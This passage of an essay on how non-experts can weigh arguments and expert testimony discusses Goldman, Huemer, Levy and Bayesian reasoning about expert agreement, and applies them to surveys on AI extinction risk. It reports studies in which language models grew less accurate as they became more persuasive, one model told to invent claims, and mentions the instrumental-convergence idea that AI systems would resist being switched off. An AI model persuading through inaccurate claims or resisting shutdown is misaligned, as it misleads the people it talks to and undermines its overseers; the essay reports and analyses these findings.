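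The main sign Goldman suggests is what he calls dialectical superiority. Suppose two engineers, Olsen and Marsh, debate at a public meeting whether to close the town's bridge. Marsh offers a rebuttal to every reason Olsen gives for closing it, while Olsen has no reply to Marsh's reasons for keeping it open. The audience can't tell whether Marsh's rebuttals are any good, but they can hear that Olsen has none. Goldman thinks this is reasonable, though inconclusive, evidence that Marsh knows more about the question.

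Goldman insists that he does not mean debating skill. Quick, smooth answers may suggest that a speaker has already thought through the objections, but experienced debaters and coached witnesses can give such answers without knowing the subject. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay for it, as in courts that rely on hired expert witnesses.

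A novice cannot tell a sound rebuttal from a confident bluff. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, takes disputes over climate change as his example and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. Dialectical superiority is probably more useful on paper than in a live debate. A reader with two articles and plenty of time can list one side's objections and see which of them the other side never mentions. This takes less knowledge than judging whether an answer is good.

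### Persuasion and accuracy

Large experiments with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have measured how weakly an argument's persuasiveness is related to its accuracy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. The researchers told the model which stance to argue for, from a politically balanced list of 707, and which of eight persuasion strategies to use. Participants rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

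Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the instruction to be persuasive. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The researchers also rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. They used a language model with web search for this, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were more accurate than not, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When OpenAI's GPT-4o, in its March 2025 version, had instructions to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other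 instructions. Changes in how developers or researchers had adapted a model showed a similar pattern:

| Change to the model | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Open-source models that generate several replies and send the one predicted to persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open-source models trained to imitate earlier successful conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |

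People were apparently persuaded by the amount of evidence the models offered, rather than by the falsehoods in it. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive. The models also made more mistakes when they produced more evidence. Since the researchers had chosen the stance in advance, being persuaded gave a participant little evidence about whether the stance was right.

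A later study bears on Goldman's warning about quick and smooth speakers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set language models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had picked the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The models still shifted people's views 4.6 points more. They answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

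Participants in that study also rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings had almost no correlation (0.05) with the partner's actual share of inaccurate claims. But the participants were paid volunteers in a live conversation, and someone who stops to look things up may do better. The models' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

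### Learned helplessness

If false arguments persuade about as well as true ones, it may be wise in some fields to stop letting arguments change your mind. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and rationalist blogger, recommends this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes. The case seemed so obviously correct that he could barely be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed just as obviously correct. The replies to the rebuttals then convinced him too, and this went on for several more rounds.

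Alexander got out of this by reading other cranks. Each had evidence that seemed unanswerable, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. If ten incompatible theories all strike a reader as practically proven, at least nine are false, so this reader's sense of proof is right at most one time in ten. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to simply believe the professors. His reason, in Bayesian terms, is that if a false argument would sound just as convincing as a true one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and his credence should not change.

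He limits the advice to carefully built arguments in fields he knows little about, and says he trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He also admits that only people who never learn this helplessness can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

The essay's first commenter, celandine13, respected the argument but rejected it. Faced with a strange claim, celandine13 reads a scholarly paper or two, asks experts, and makes checks that need little specialist knowledge, such as whether the study had 15 subjects or 15,000, whether the theory needs five separate things to be true at once, and whether the arithmetic is right. Another reader replied that they knew people with science doctorates who sounded just as confident and thought global warming was a hoax. A third said that in the dispute over evolution, anyone who keeps reading the replies and counter-replies eventually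 sees which side is right. Alexander answered that evolution is an unusually easy case, because experts have rebutted creationists point by point, which historians rarely do with pseudohistory.

Checks like celandine13's catch a lot of bad work, so helplessness seems too strong as a general policy. But they can only show that an argument is bad. An argument that passes all of them may still rest on a false premise that few readers know enough to spot, and Velikovsky's readers were in roughly that position.

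Some readers of the AI debate find opposing arguments compelling. A reporter trained in philosophy describes this in the Vox article *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*. The reporter had read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI much smarter than humanity would almost certainly kill everyone. The reporter found their arguments compelling, but also found the arguments of people who expect AI to be a normal technology like electricity compelling, and compares this to the drawing that looks like a rabbit one moment and a duck the next. Readers who have had this experience know that, on this subject, they can find a case compelling whether or not it is true, so finding one compelling should change their credence very little.

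### Huemer's case for deference

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2005) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is gullible. In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, he imagines an ordinary person who wants a true belief about a public controversy but would rather have no belief than a false one. This person could adopt the view of most experts (which he calls credulity), suspend judgement (scepticism), or weigh the arguments while giving no weight to who accepts them (critical thinking). Huemer argues that critical thinking is almost never the best of the three, although teachers usually recommend it.

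His main comparison is between two measuring instruments, one right 80 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. Anyone who could use only one would choose the first, even if the second were their own eyes. Experts on a question are intelligent and well informed, and they have studied it for years. If they agree, a person who thinks it through alone will either reach the same view and gain nothing, disagree and probably be wrong, or remain undecided and miss a truth they could have learned from the experts. If the experts are divided, people better placed to answer the question have failed to settle it, so the person has little reason to trust whatever answer they reach.

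Huemer also imagines a student who has passed a course in critical thinking and who, after careful study, tells you that moral statements do not describe facts. Most people would not adopt this view on the student's word, which suggests they think the method is unreliable when an average student uses it. If so, it is hard to see why the student should rely on it.

One reply is that readers can use both the experts' verdict and their own judgement. Say a claim starts at 50 percent and the experts' verdict alone raises it to 80 percent. If the reader's judgement is less reliable but errs independently, the probability might rise to 86 percent when the reader agrees with the experts and fall to 73 percent when the reader disagrees. The reader's judgement never overturns the experts' verdict here, but it changes how confident the reader should be. Huemer accepts that an ideal reasoner would gain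 from the extra information. He objects that real people give their own impressions too much weight, and that the small gain isn't worth the risk. That may be true of many people, but it is a reason to give one's own check little weight, which is less drastic than giving up on checking.

Other critics question what he means by critical thinking. *Critical thinking and epistemic responsibility* (2013) objects that critical thinkers don't reject all reliance on authority. This seems right, but it leaves open how much weight they should give to authority and how much to their own reasoning. Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, defends critical thinking on the grounds that people form a critical identity by practicing it. That may well be valuable, but it doesn't make their conclusions more likely to be true.

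Huemer allows two exceptions. Critical thinking may be the only option for a private decision that no expert has discussed. It may also be the best option if there is good reason to believe that the question is fairly easy and that bias has kept many experts from examining it properly. Many people on both sides of the AI dispute would say that the second exception applies to their opponents. By Huemer's standard, they need evidence that the experts are more biased than they are, and he notes that intelligence can make bias worse by helping people rationalise.

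His advice to suspend judgement when experts disagree also needs care if the subject is a risk. Someone who suspends judgement about whether AI could cause extinction still has some credence that it could, and even a credence of a few percent might matter to a decision.

### Experts who judge outside their field

Expertise in one subject does not protect a person from these problems in another. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) uses the term "epistemic trespassers" for people who are competent in one field but judge questions in another where they are not. He argues that trespassing is very common, that we should doubt whether trespassers are reliable, and that recognising this should make people more modest. A trespasser may be harder to correct than an ordinary novice, because years of being right about one subject can convince someone that they have good judgement in general.

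Critics ask how anyone knows where one field ends and another begins. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, asks who assigned the territory and complains that Ballantyne neglects the good outsiders can do. Ballantyne admits that astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks, but he dismisses astrology because he does not think their methods are reliable. *On epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, a post on LessWrong, replies that this reasoning will convince only people who already agree, and that one could dismiss religion or critical theory in the same way.

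The boundaries of expertise are especially unclear for AI extinction risk. Machine learning researchers know how today's systems work, but the argument also depends on how institutions behave under competition, how attackers defeat defences and what follows from having a goal. No existing profession covers all of this. Geoffrey Hinton, who warns of extinction, and Yann LeCun, who dismisses the fear, are both experts on some steps of the argument and well-informed outsiders on others. So it is more useful to ask which premises a person is an expert on than whether they are an expert on AI.

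Levy extends Ballantyne's worry to novices. If a distinguished physicist is unreliable about virology, a novice who tries to settle a dispute between virologists must be at least as unreliable. Levy does not think deference is an easy solution, though his point might seem to support Huemer. A novice who wants to defer must first work out which experts to believe, and Levy argues that this also takes expertise. His complaint about smooth debaters is one example, and he makes a similar case against Goldman's four other kinds of evidence: agreement among experts, credentials, interests and track records.

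In Levy's view, people use such signs only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts a dissident institute will trust its fellows. Neither has been careless, and checking more credentials would not help the one whose initial trust was misplaced. Levy concludes that philosophers should stop looking for rules that novices can apply and instead work on making reliable sources easier to recognise.

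Levy's argument is strongest for long-running disputes in which one side deliberately imitates expertise. The easy signs have already failed in these disputes, or most people would have stopped arguing. But he sets a high standard for the signs. A novice who only wants to move from 50 to 60 percent confidence needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and weak signs can provide that even if they can't settle the dispute. Levy does say that reminders to check credentials and funding are sometimes helpful.

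### When the content is enough

In some parts of mathematics, people who can follow an argument hardly need to know who wrote it. In April 2013, Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, sent a paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. He was in his late fifties, had published very little, and had once worked in a sandwich shop. The paper proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. Nobody had proved this for any fixed number before.

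Specialists checked the paper in detail for the journal and found it correct, and the journal accepted it about five weeks after receiving it. Zhang had built on a method that leading number theorists already knew but had failed to push far enough, so the referees could see which step was new. Within months, other mathematicians had reworked the proof and reduced his bound from 70 million to 4,680, which they could not have done without understanding why the proof worked.

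Michael Atiyah, by contrast, had won the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, the two highest honours in mathematics, when he announced in 2018 that he had a simple proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz, Atiyah expected scepticism and said in his lecture that nobody believes any proof of the hypothesis.

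The physicist Luboš Motl rejected the proof on his blog the same day, in *Nice try but I am now 99% confident that Atiyah's proof of RH is wrong, hopeless* (2018). Motl wrote down an altered version of the function, with a few zeros moved off the line. As Motl read it, Atiyah's reasoning did not use what is special about the primes, so it would also have shown that the altered function could not exist. A personal blog is a weak source, but this hardly matters to a reader who can follow the mathematics and check the objection.

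Most people can't follow either argument, so they rely on mathematicians' testimony that Zhang was right and Atiyah was wrong. Computer-checked proofs reduce the need for such testimony. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, notes that it is far too long for any human to check.

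The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of formal mathematics, certified the proof the next day. *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mint, 2026) quotes their statement that both the proof and the statement of the hypothesis are correct. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, language models make mistakes, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. These were reasons to doubt the speaker, but none of them counted against the proof once the checkers had accepted it, which makes this an unusually complete case of screening off.

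A reader still has to trust two things, and the first is the formal statement. A computer will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so a small change in the definition could have made the result worthless. According to the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, the people who checked the proof used two separate comparison tools to confirm that it established the hypothesis exactly as Mathlib had already defined it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also confirmed that the main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption. A person still has to read the definition and agree that it matches what Riemann meant, but that is far less work than reading the proof.

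The second is the checker. Lean uses a small program called the kernel to verify each step, and Hindustan Times points out that Lean has had bugs. People usually guard against this by running several kernels written separately in different languages, which are unlikely to share a bug. Several such programs accepted this proof. Mint reports that two of them have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect argument. It also reports that the checks used an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

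Readers who don't run the software are also trusting the people who did. But those people are reporting the result of a mechanical test that anyone with a suitable computer can repeat, and dozens of people had already recompiled the proof without finding an error. They would be much less likely to all be wrong than several experts would be to share a mistaken judgement.

This method would not settle the argument about AI extinction. Someone could write that argument in Lean, and the kernel might confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises. But people mostly dispute the premises, which Lean cannot test.

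### Testing your own competence

Most arguments fall between Velikovsky's and Zhang's, and readers differ in what they can judge. In *Non experts*, Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) criticise Goldman's followers for imagining novices who are always competent and unbiased. They distinguish the ability to assess a message's content from the ability to assess its source, and a person may have one without the other. Someone who does badly on the following tests should give their own check a ratio close to 1, but may still learn something from who accepts the argument and why.

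1. Mark each premise as one you have checked, one you could check, or one you are taking on trust. If the conclusion depends on a premise you are taking on trust, you have only partly checked the argument.
2. Find an argument in the same field that specialists agree is wrong, and look for the mistake before you read their explanation. If you can't find it, you would probably miss a similar mistake in the argument you are judging.
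3. Read the best case for the opposite conclusion. If it convinces you as much as the first one did, your sense of being convinced is not telling you which is true.
4. Name the premise that the strongest critic rejects, and say what evidence would show that the critic is right.
5. Try the same reasoning on a case where you already know the answer, as Motl did with the altered function. If you can't think of such a case, you may not understand the argument well enough to judge it.

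## Weighing credentials and agreement among experts

Readers who find they can't reliably check an argument themselves can still learn from people who know the field. They then have to decide how much a speaker's qualifications should count, and whether ten experts who agree are better evidence than one.

### Why everyone relies on experts

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that everyone has to rely on experts, including the experts themselves. One of his examples was a physics paper whose 99 authors had measured how long one kind of subatomic particle lasts. No single person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. If people know only what they have checked for themselves, then not even the physicists who published the result knew it. Hardwig thought it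 more sensible to accept that knowledge can rest on trust. If Ben has good reason to believe that Ann has good reasons for a claim, he has good reason to believe the claim, even if he would not understand her evidence.

Hardwig called this trust blind, because a layperson cannot inspect the expert's reasons. Goldman agrees that novices lack those reasons but objects to the word "blind". If your eyes are closed and a bystander calls out the make and colour of each passing car, you may reasonably believe the bystander. If you then open your eyes and see that the bystander is wearing a blindfold, you should stop believing the earlier descriptions, although you have learned nothing about those cars. Novices can also look for evidence about whether an expert is reliable, even when they cannot inspect the expert's reasons.

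### What a credential certifies

Goldman defines an expert in a subject as someone who has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people, and who can use that knowledge to answer new questions. The expert must also know a substantial amount, since being slightly less wrong than everybody else is not enough. *What do experts know* challenges definitions of this kind with the example of an undergraduate who has taken one chemistry course and knows more chemistry than most people, but is not a chemistry expert. The philosopher Michel Croce prefers to define experts by their ability to do research. Goldman's definition is probably more useful to a novice who wants an answer, since a brilliant researcher whose conclusions are false would not help.

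Goldman also distinguishes the main questions of a field from questions about the state of the evidence and what leading researchers think of it. Someone who knows the evidence thoroughly but draws the wrong conclusion is an expert only in a weaker sense. On AI extinction risk, nobody can yet tell who is an expert in the strong sense, because nobody knows the answer. A novice can at most find out who knows the evidence and the arguments.

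Novices usually start with credentials, such as degrees, licences and professional posts. Goldman treats these as a form of agreement among experts. Examiners pass candidates who have mastered what the examiners consider the fundamental methods and basic facts. A town can therefore infer from a structural engineer's licence that other engineers would probably assess its bridge in much the same way.

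A credential is only as good as the people who award it. A college of astrology could examine its students strictly, but its diplomas would show only that they had mastered astrology. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had far less expertise than their many credentials suggested.

A credential also covers only the kinds of question that examiners can mark. Engineering examiners know how much load a beam can carry, so they can fail a candidate who gets it wrong, but nobody could mark an exam question about whether AI will cause human extinction. A doctorate in machine learning shows that its holder can build and test AI models, which is relevant to only some steps of the argument for AI extinction risk.

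Some sceptics have credentials that fit a particular step of the argument well. Some people who warn of extinction suggest that an AI system could kill everyone with an engineered virus. Asked about this in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, compared building such a virus to assembling Lego without instructions, where one piece out of place makes the whole thing collapse. He thought the attempt would more likely fail. Geoffrey Hinton has also named viruses as a likely means, but his prizes are for work on neural networks. Xing's word should count for more than Hinton's on how hard it is to make a virus today, but his training gives him a smaller advantage in judging how much easier it would be for a system far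 more capable than any biologist.

### When experience trains judgement

Experts often cannot spell out the reasons for a judgement, so a novice needs to know when experience alone makes it trustworthy. Two psychologists who had long held nearly opposite views about this tried to settle it together. Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and nurses who make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions:

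1. The environment must be regular, so that the signs a person can see are reliably related to what happens next.
2. The person must have had long practice in that environment, with prompt and clear feedback.

An anaesthetist finds out within minutes whether a patient has reacted as expected, but a radiologist may never learn whether a shadow on an X-ray was a tumour, and so has less chance to improve. Even decades of practice may teach stock pickers and long-range political forecasters little, because the events they try to predict are so irregular. Kahneman and Klein noted that people can feel just as confident when they have neither regular patterns nor good feedback to learn from, and that the same professional may have trained judgement for some tasks and not others.

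Forecasts of AI catastrophe meet neither condition. Nobody has seen a series of similar cases from which to learn the warning signs, and someone who puts the risk at 10 percent may wait decades without finding out whether the estimate was good. Machine learning researchers do get quick feedback about whether a new training method works, so their hunches about that deserve respect. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues make a similar point in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, where they describe the 2,778 researchers they surveyed in October 2023 as experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

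The answers to that survey support the description. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Among those who estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. The form of the question also affected the forecasts about tasks, which reached 50 percent in 17 years among people who named a year for a given probability and in 34 years among people who gave a probability for a given year. A trained sense of when something will happen should not depend so heavily on the form of the question.

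Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, so an expert who gives explicit reasons may still have a good case. But if an expert offers only a number, thirty years in the field should add little to its credibility, whether the number is close to 0 or close to 100.

### Ten experts or one guru

Most people would trust a claim more if ten experts believed it than if one did. Goldman used Bayes' rule to show when this is right. Suppose Olsen, the engineer who wants to close the town's bridge, gains the support of a second engineer, Reyes. Let H be the claim that the bridge is unsafe, O the fact that Olsen believes it and R the fact that Reyes does. The probability that both believe it is the probability that Olsen does, multiplied by the probability that Reyes does given that Olsen does. The likelihood ratio for their agreement therefore has two factors:

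P(O and R | H) / P(O and R | not H) = [P(O | H) / P(O | not H)] × [P(R | O and H) / P(R | O and not H)]

The first factor is the ratio for Olsen's belief alone. The second is what Reyes's agreement adds, and it is greater than 1 only if Reyes is more likely to agree with Olsen when the bridge is unsafe than when it is safe. If Reyes believes whatever Olsen believes, both probabilities in the second factor are 1, so Reyes adds nothing. The same is true if Reyes follows Olsen only 80 percent of the time but does so equally often whether Olsen is right or wrong, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is also 1.

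Agreement within a group is stronger evidence when its members reach their beliefs independently. Suppose ten experts do so, and each is twice as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. Their agreement has a ratio of 2^10, or 1,024. If a guru has a ratio of 2 and nine followers copy everything the guru says, the group's combined ratio is still 2. Someone who starts with a credence of 10 percent in the claim should go to 99 percent after hearing the ten experts agree, but only to 18 percent after hearing the guru's group agree.

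A second expert's agreement can add support even if the two experts have talked. Reyes might inspect the bridge without knowing what Olsen thinks, or might listen to Olsen's reasons, think of several objections Olsen missed, and find that none of them works. Either way, Reyes would have had a chance to notice a mistake.

A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If three independent engineers, each with a ratio of 2, say a bridge is unsafe, and a guru with nine copying followers says it is safe, the evidence favours the three by 8 to 2. Goldman assumes that creationists depend more heavily on their leaders than evolutionary scientists do, so a novice need not side with creationists even if they outnumber the scientists. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that novices should treat experts as independent unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman answered that this is not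 a safe assumption, because people in the same field very often take their views from the same third person.

David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, defends a qualified version of siding with the greater number of experts. Goldman relies on the principle that a hearer should give no extra weight to additional people whose opinions depend entirely on someone else's, but Coady says this is not generally true. He thinks Goldman's formal argument for the principle contains an illegitimate assumption, and he finds the examples of gurus and rumours unconvincing.

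The principle could fail if people's decision to follow a guru is evidence of the guru's reliability, even when they know nothing about the claim itself. Suppose a hearer thinks a guru is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90 percent of the time, or a bad one, who is right half the time. The guru's word then has a ratio of about 2.3. Now suppose that people who have watched the guru for years become followers 60 percent of the time if the guru is good and 20 percent of the time if the guru is bad, and that followers copy everything the guru says. Learning that one such person has joined raises the ratio for the guru's claim from 2.3 to 4, and learning that nine have joined independently raises it to almost 9.

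So Coady appears to be right about the principle. Goldman's formula still holds, because in this example a follower is more likely to be present and agreeing if the claim is true. But however many followers join, the ratio cannot exceed 9, the ratio for a guru known to be good. That limit does not apply to ten independent experts. Even in this example, followers who grew up in the group, or joined because their friends had, would add little or no support for the claim.

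Zach Barnett offers a test that novices may find easier to apply. If you could have predicted with certainty that a group would agree, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one member's belief. Once you have taken into account why a guru's followers joined, you could predict that they would accept the guru's next claim, so their agreement adds no further evidence.

### What AI researchers believe about extinction

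These rules matter for AI extinction risk because both sides appeal to expert opinion. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many other researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The signatures show that some qualified people take the risk seriously, which refutes the claim that none do. But they do not show how many people read the statement and declined to sign. Surveys are better for that because they also count the people who disagree.

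AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has run the best-known series of surveys of AI researchers since 2016. It writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It carried out the newest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, reports them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger survey that researchers at University College London ran with a different approach.

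| When | Invited | Analysed | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 (AI Impacts) | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | Probability that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| June–July 2024 (University College London) | 99,516 | 4,260 | 7.6% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
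| December 2024 (AI Impacts) | 19,874 | 1,580 | 10% | Same as in 2023 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

The full phrase in the AI Impacts question is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who expects AI systems to make all important decisions while billions of people live on would include that outcome in their answer, so the figures are not estimates of the chance that everyone dies.

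In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of a question about the probability of extinction from AI. The first asked about future AI advances in general, the second asked only about people being unable to control advanced AI, and the third was the first limited to the next hundred years. The median answer was 10 percent for the second version and 5 percent for the others. Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be more probable than all kinds together. This is another sign that the numbers are rough impressions. The median for the general version rose from 5 to 10 percent between 2023 and the end of 2024, and Portfolio reports that 26 percent of respondents across all three versions gave at least a 25 percent chance.

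Response rates were low, so people who fear AI may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that this cannot explain the result. The invitation did not mention risk, the organisation paid people to take part, and about 95 percent of those who answered a first question in 2023 reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of machines smarter than humans also gave a median of 5 percent, the same as everyone else.

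That last fact is good evidence against the charge of bias, but it also weakens the survey as evidence about extinction. If people who can hardly remember thinking about the question give the same answer as those who have studied it, many may be repeating a figure common in their profession. By Goldman's rule, more than a thousand such answers might provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

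O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts question treats researchers as though they had special access to the future, and that it hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. In their own survey, respondents most often named malicious use of AI (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent) and misinformation (8.8 percent) as their greatest worry, and 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. The survey's 7.6 percent response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the analysed answers came from 4.3 percent of the people invited.

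The finding that only 3 percent worry most about existential risk is compatible with a median of 10 percent, because someone can see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe in the distant future and still worry more about fraud this year. The two surveys conflict mainly over whether extinction dominates researchers' thinking about AI, and O'Donovan and colleagues asked the more relevant question about that. Most researchers do not dismiss the possibility of extinction, and the AI Impacts question is more relevant on that point.

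Both surveys took place before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, and more recent ones ask about different events. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. For the period up to 2100, the median was 2 percent if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. About 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8 percent not at all plausible.

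The figure of 10 percent appears often, and for very different events. The AI Impacts median for extinction or disempowerment at any time is 10 percent, and so is the Forecasting Research Institute's median for the death of a tenth of humanity under rapid progress. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that a panel of more than 270 experts also gave 10 percent to a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. Hinton has used the same figure for extinction within a decade. The groups and conditions differ, so these answers do not strictly contradict one another, but "10 percent" seems often to mean something like "unlikely, but far too likely to ignore".

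Language models give the same figure. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median estimate was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of estimates ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than among human experts. Counting these as 241 independent opinions would repeat the mistake about the guru. Developers train their models on much of the same text, including reports of what AI researchers have said, so the models would probably agree on about 10 percent even if the true risk were very different.

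### Whether AI experts know the arguments

A survey of experts is more useful if they know the argument they are judging. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who had worked or published in machine learning, about 10 percent of those he had emailed. He asked how well they knew several ideas, including instrumental convergence, the claim in the usual argument for AI risk that almost any goal gives an AI system reason to avoid being switched off.

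Of these experts, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Another 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, which does not match these figures.) Thirty-three percent had no real knowledge of the "alignment problem", the difficulty of making AI reliably pursue human values. People who knew less about instrumental convergence were more likely to say that the risks are overstated, though the correlation was weak (0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

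His own data give some reasons for doubt. Participants also read a short passage, and the passages that argued for concern barely changed their opinions. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since people who find the worry convincing are more likely to read about it and learn its vocabulary. 51 percent of participants agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, so many apparently accepted the idea without knowing what specialists call it.

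Still, the survey shows that being called an AI expert does not guarantee expertise about extinction risk, even in Goldman's weaker sense of knowing the arguments. The safety researchers in the sample, however, knew somewhat less than the others about technical ideas in machine learning.

### Three prize winners who disagree

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the Turing Award for the same work, so a novice cannot use the award to decide which of them to believe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their estimates of AI risk as 10 to 20 percent for Hinton, 20 percent for Bengio and less than 0.01 percent for LeCun. LeCun argues that intelligence does not come with a desire to dominate, and that engineers will be able to build AI systems with safe objectives.

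Hinton and Bengio are worried and LeCun is not, but this two-to-one majority is weak evidence. Hinton and Bengio have known each other's work for decades and both spoke out in 2023, so a novice cannot assume that they reached their views independently. LeCun comes from the same small circle and once worked in Hinton's research group. His dissent shows that people with very similar training can look at the same technology and reach estimates that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

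Even combining the three numbers requires a choice of method. If we take 15 percent for Hinton, 20 percent for Bengio and 0.01 percent for LeCun, the ordinary average is about 12 percent. Another common method is to convert the probabilities to odds, multiply them and take the cube root, which gives 1.6 percent. This method gives LeCun much more influence, because going from 1 percent to 0.01 percent changes the odds about a hundredfold but the probability by less than one percentage point. His figure should carry that much weight only if he has evidence strong enough to justify it, and his training is not such evidence.

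Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to the International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. A novice can reasonably conclude from the split among experts that knowledge of neural networks does not settle the question, and that confidence in either direction would need other support.

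### Yudkowsky's missing degree

Critics of Yudkowsky often point out that he has no degree, and some treat this as a reason to ignore him. How much a missing credential matters depends on how many competent people have it. Almost everyone who can assess a bridge properly has an engineering qualification, so a person without one is probably not competent. When Yudkowsky began writing about AI risk in the early 2000s, universities offered no training in the subject. Suppose half of the people who reason well about it have a relevant doctorate, compared with a fifth of those who reason badly. The lack of a doctorate then has a likelihood ratio of 50 to 80, which lowers the odds that someone reasons well by a little over a third. This is worth taking into account, but evidence from examining the person's arguments could easily outweigh it.

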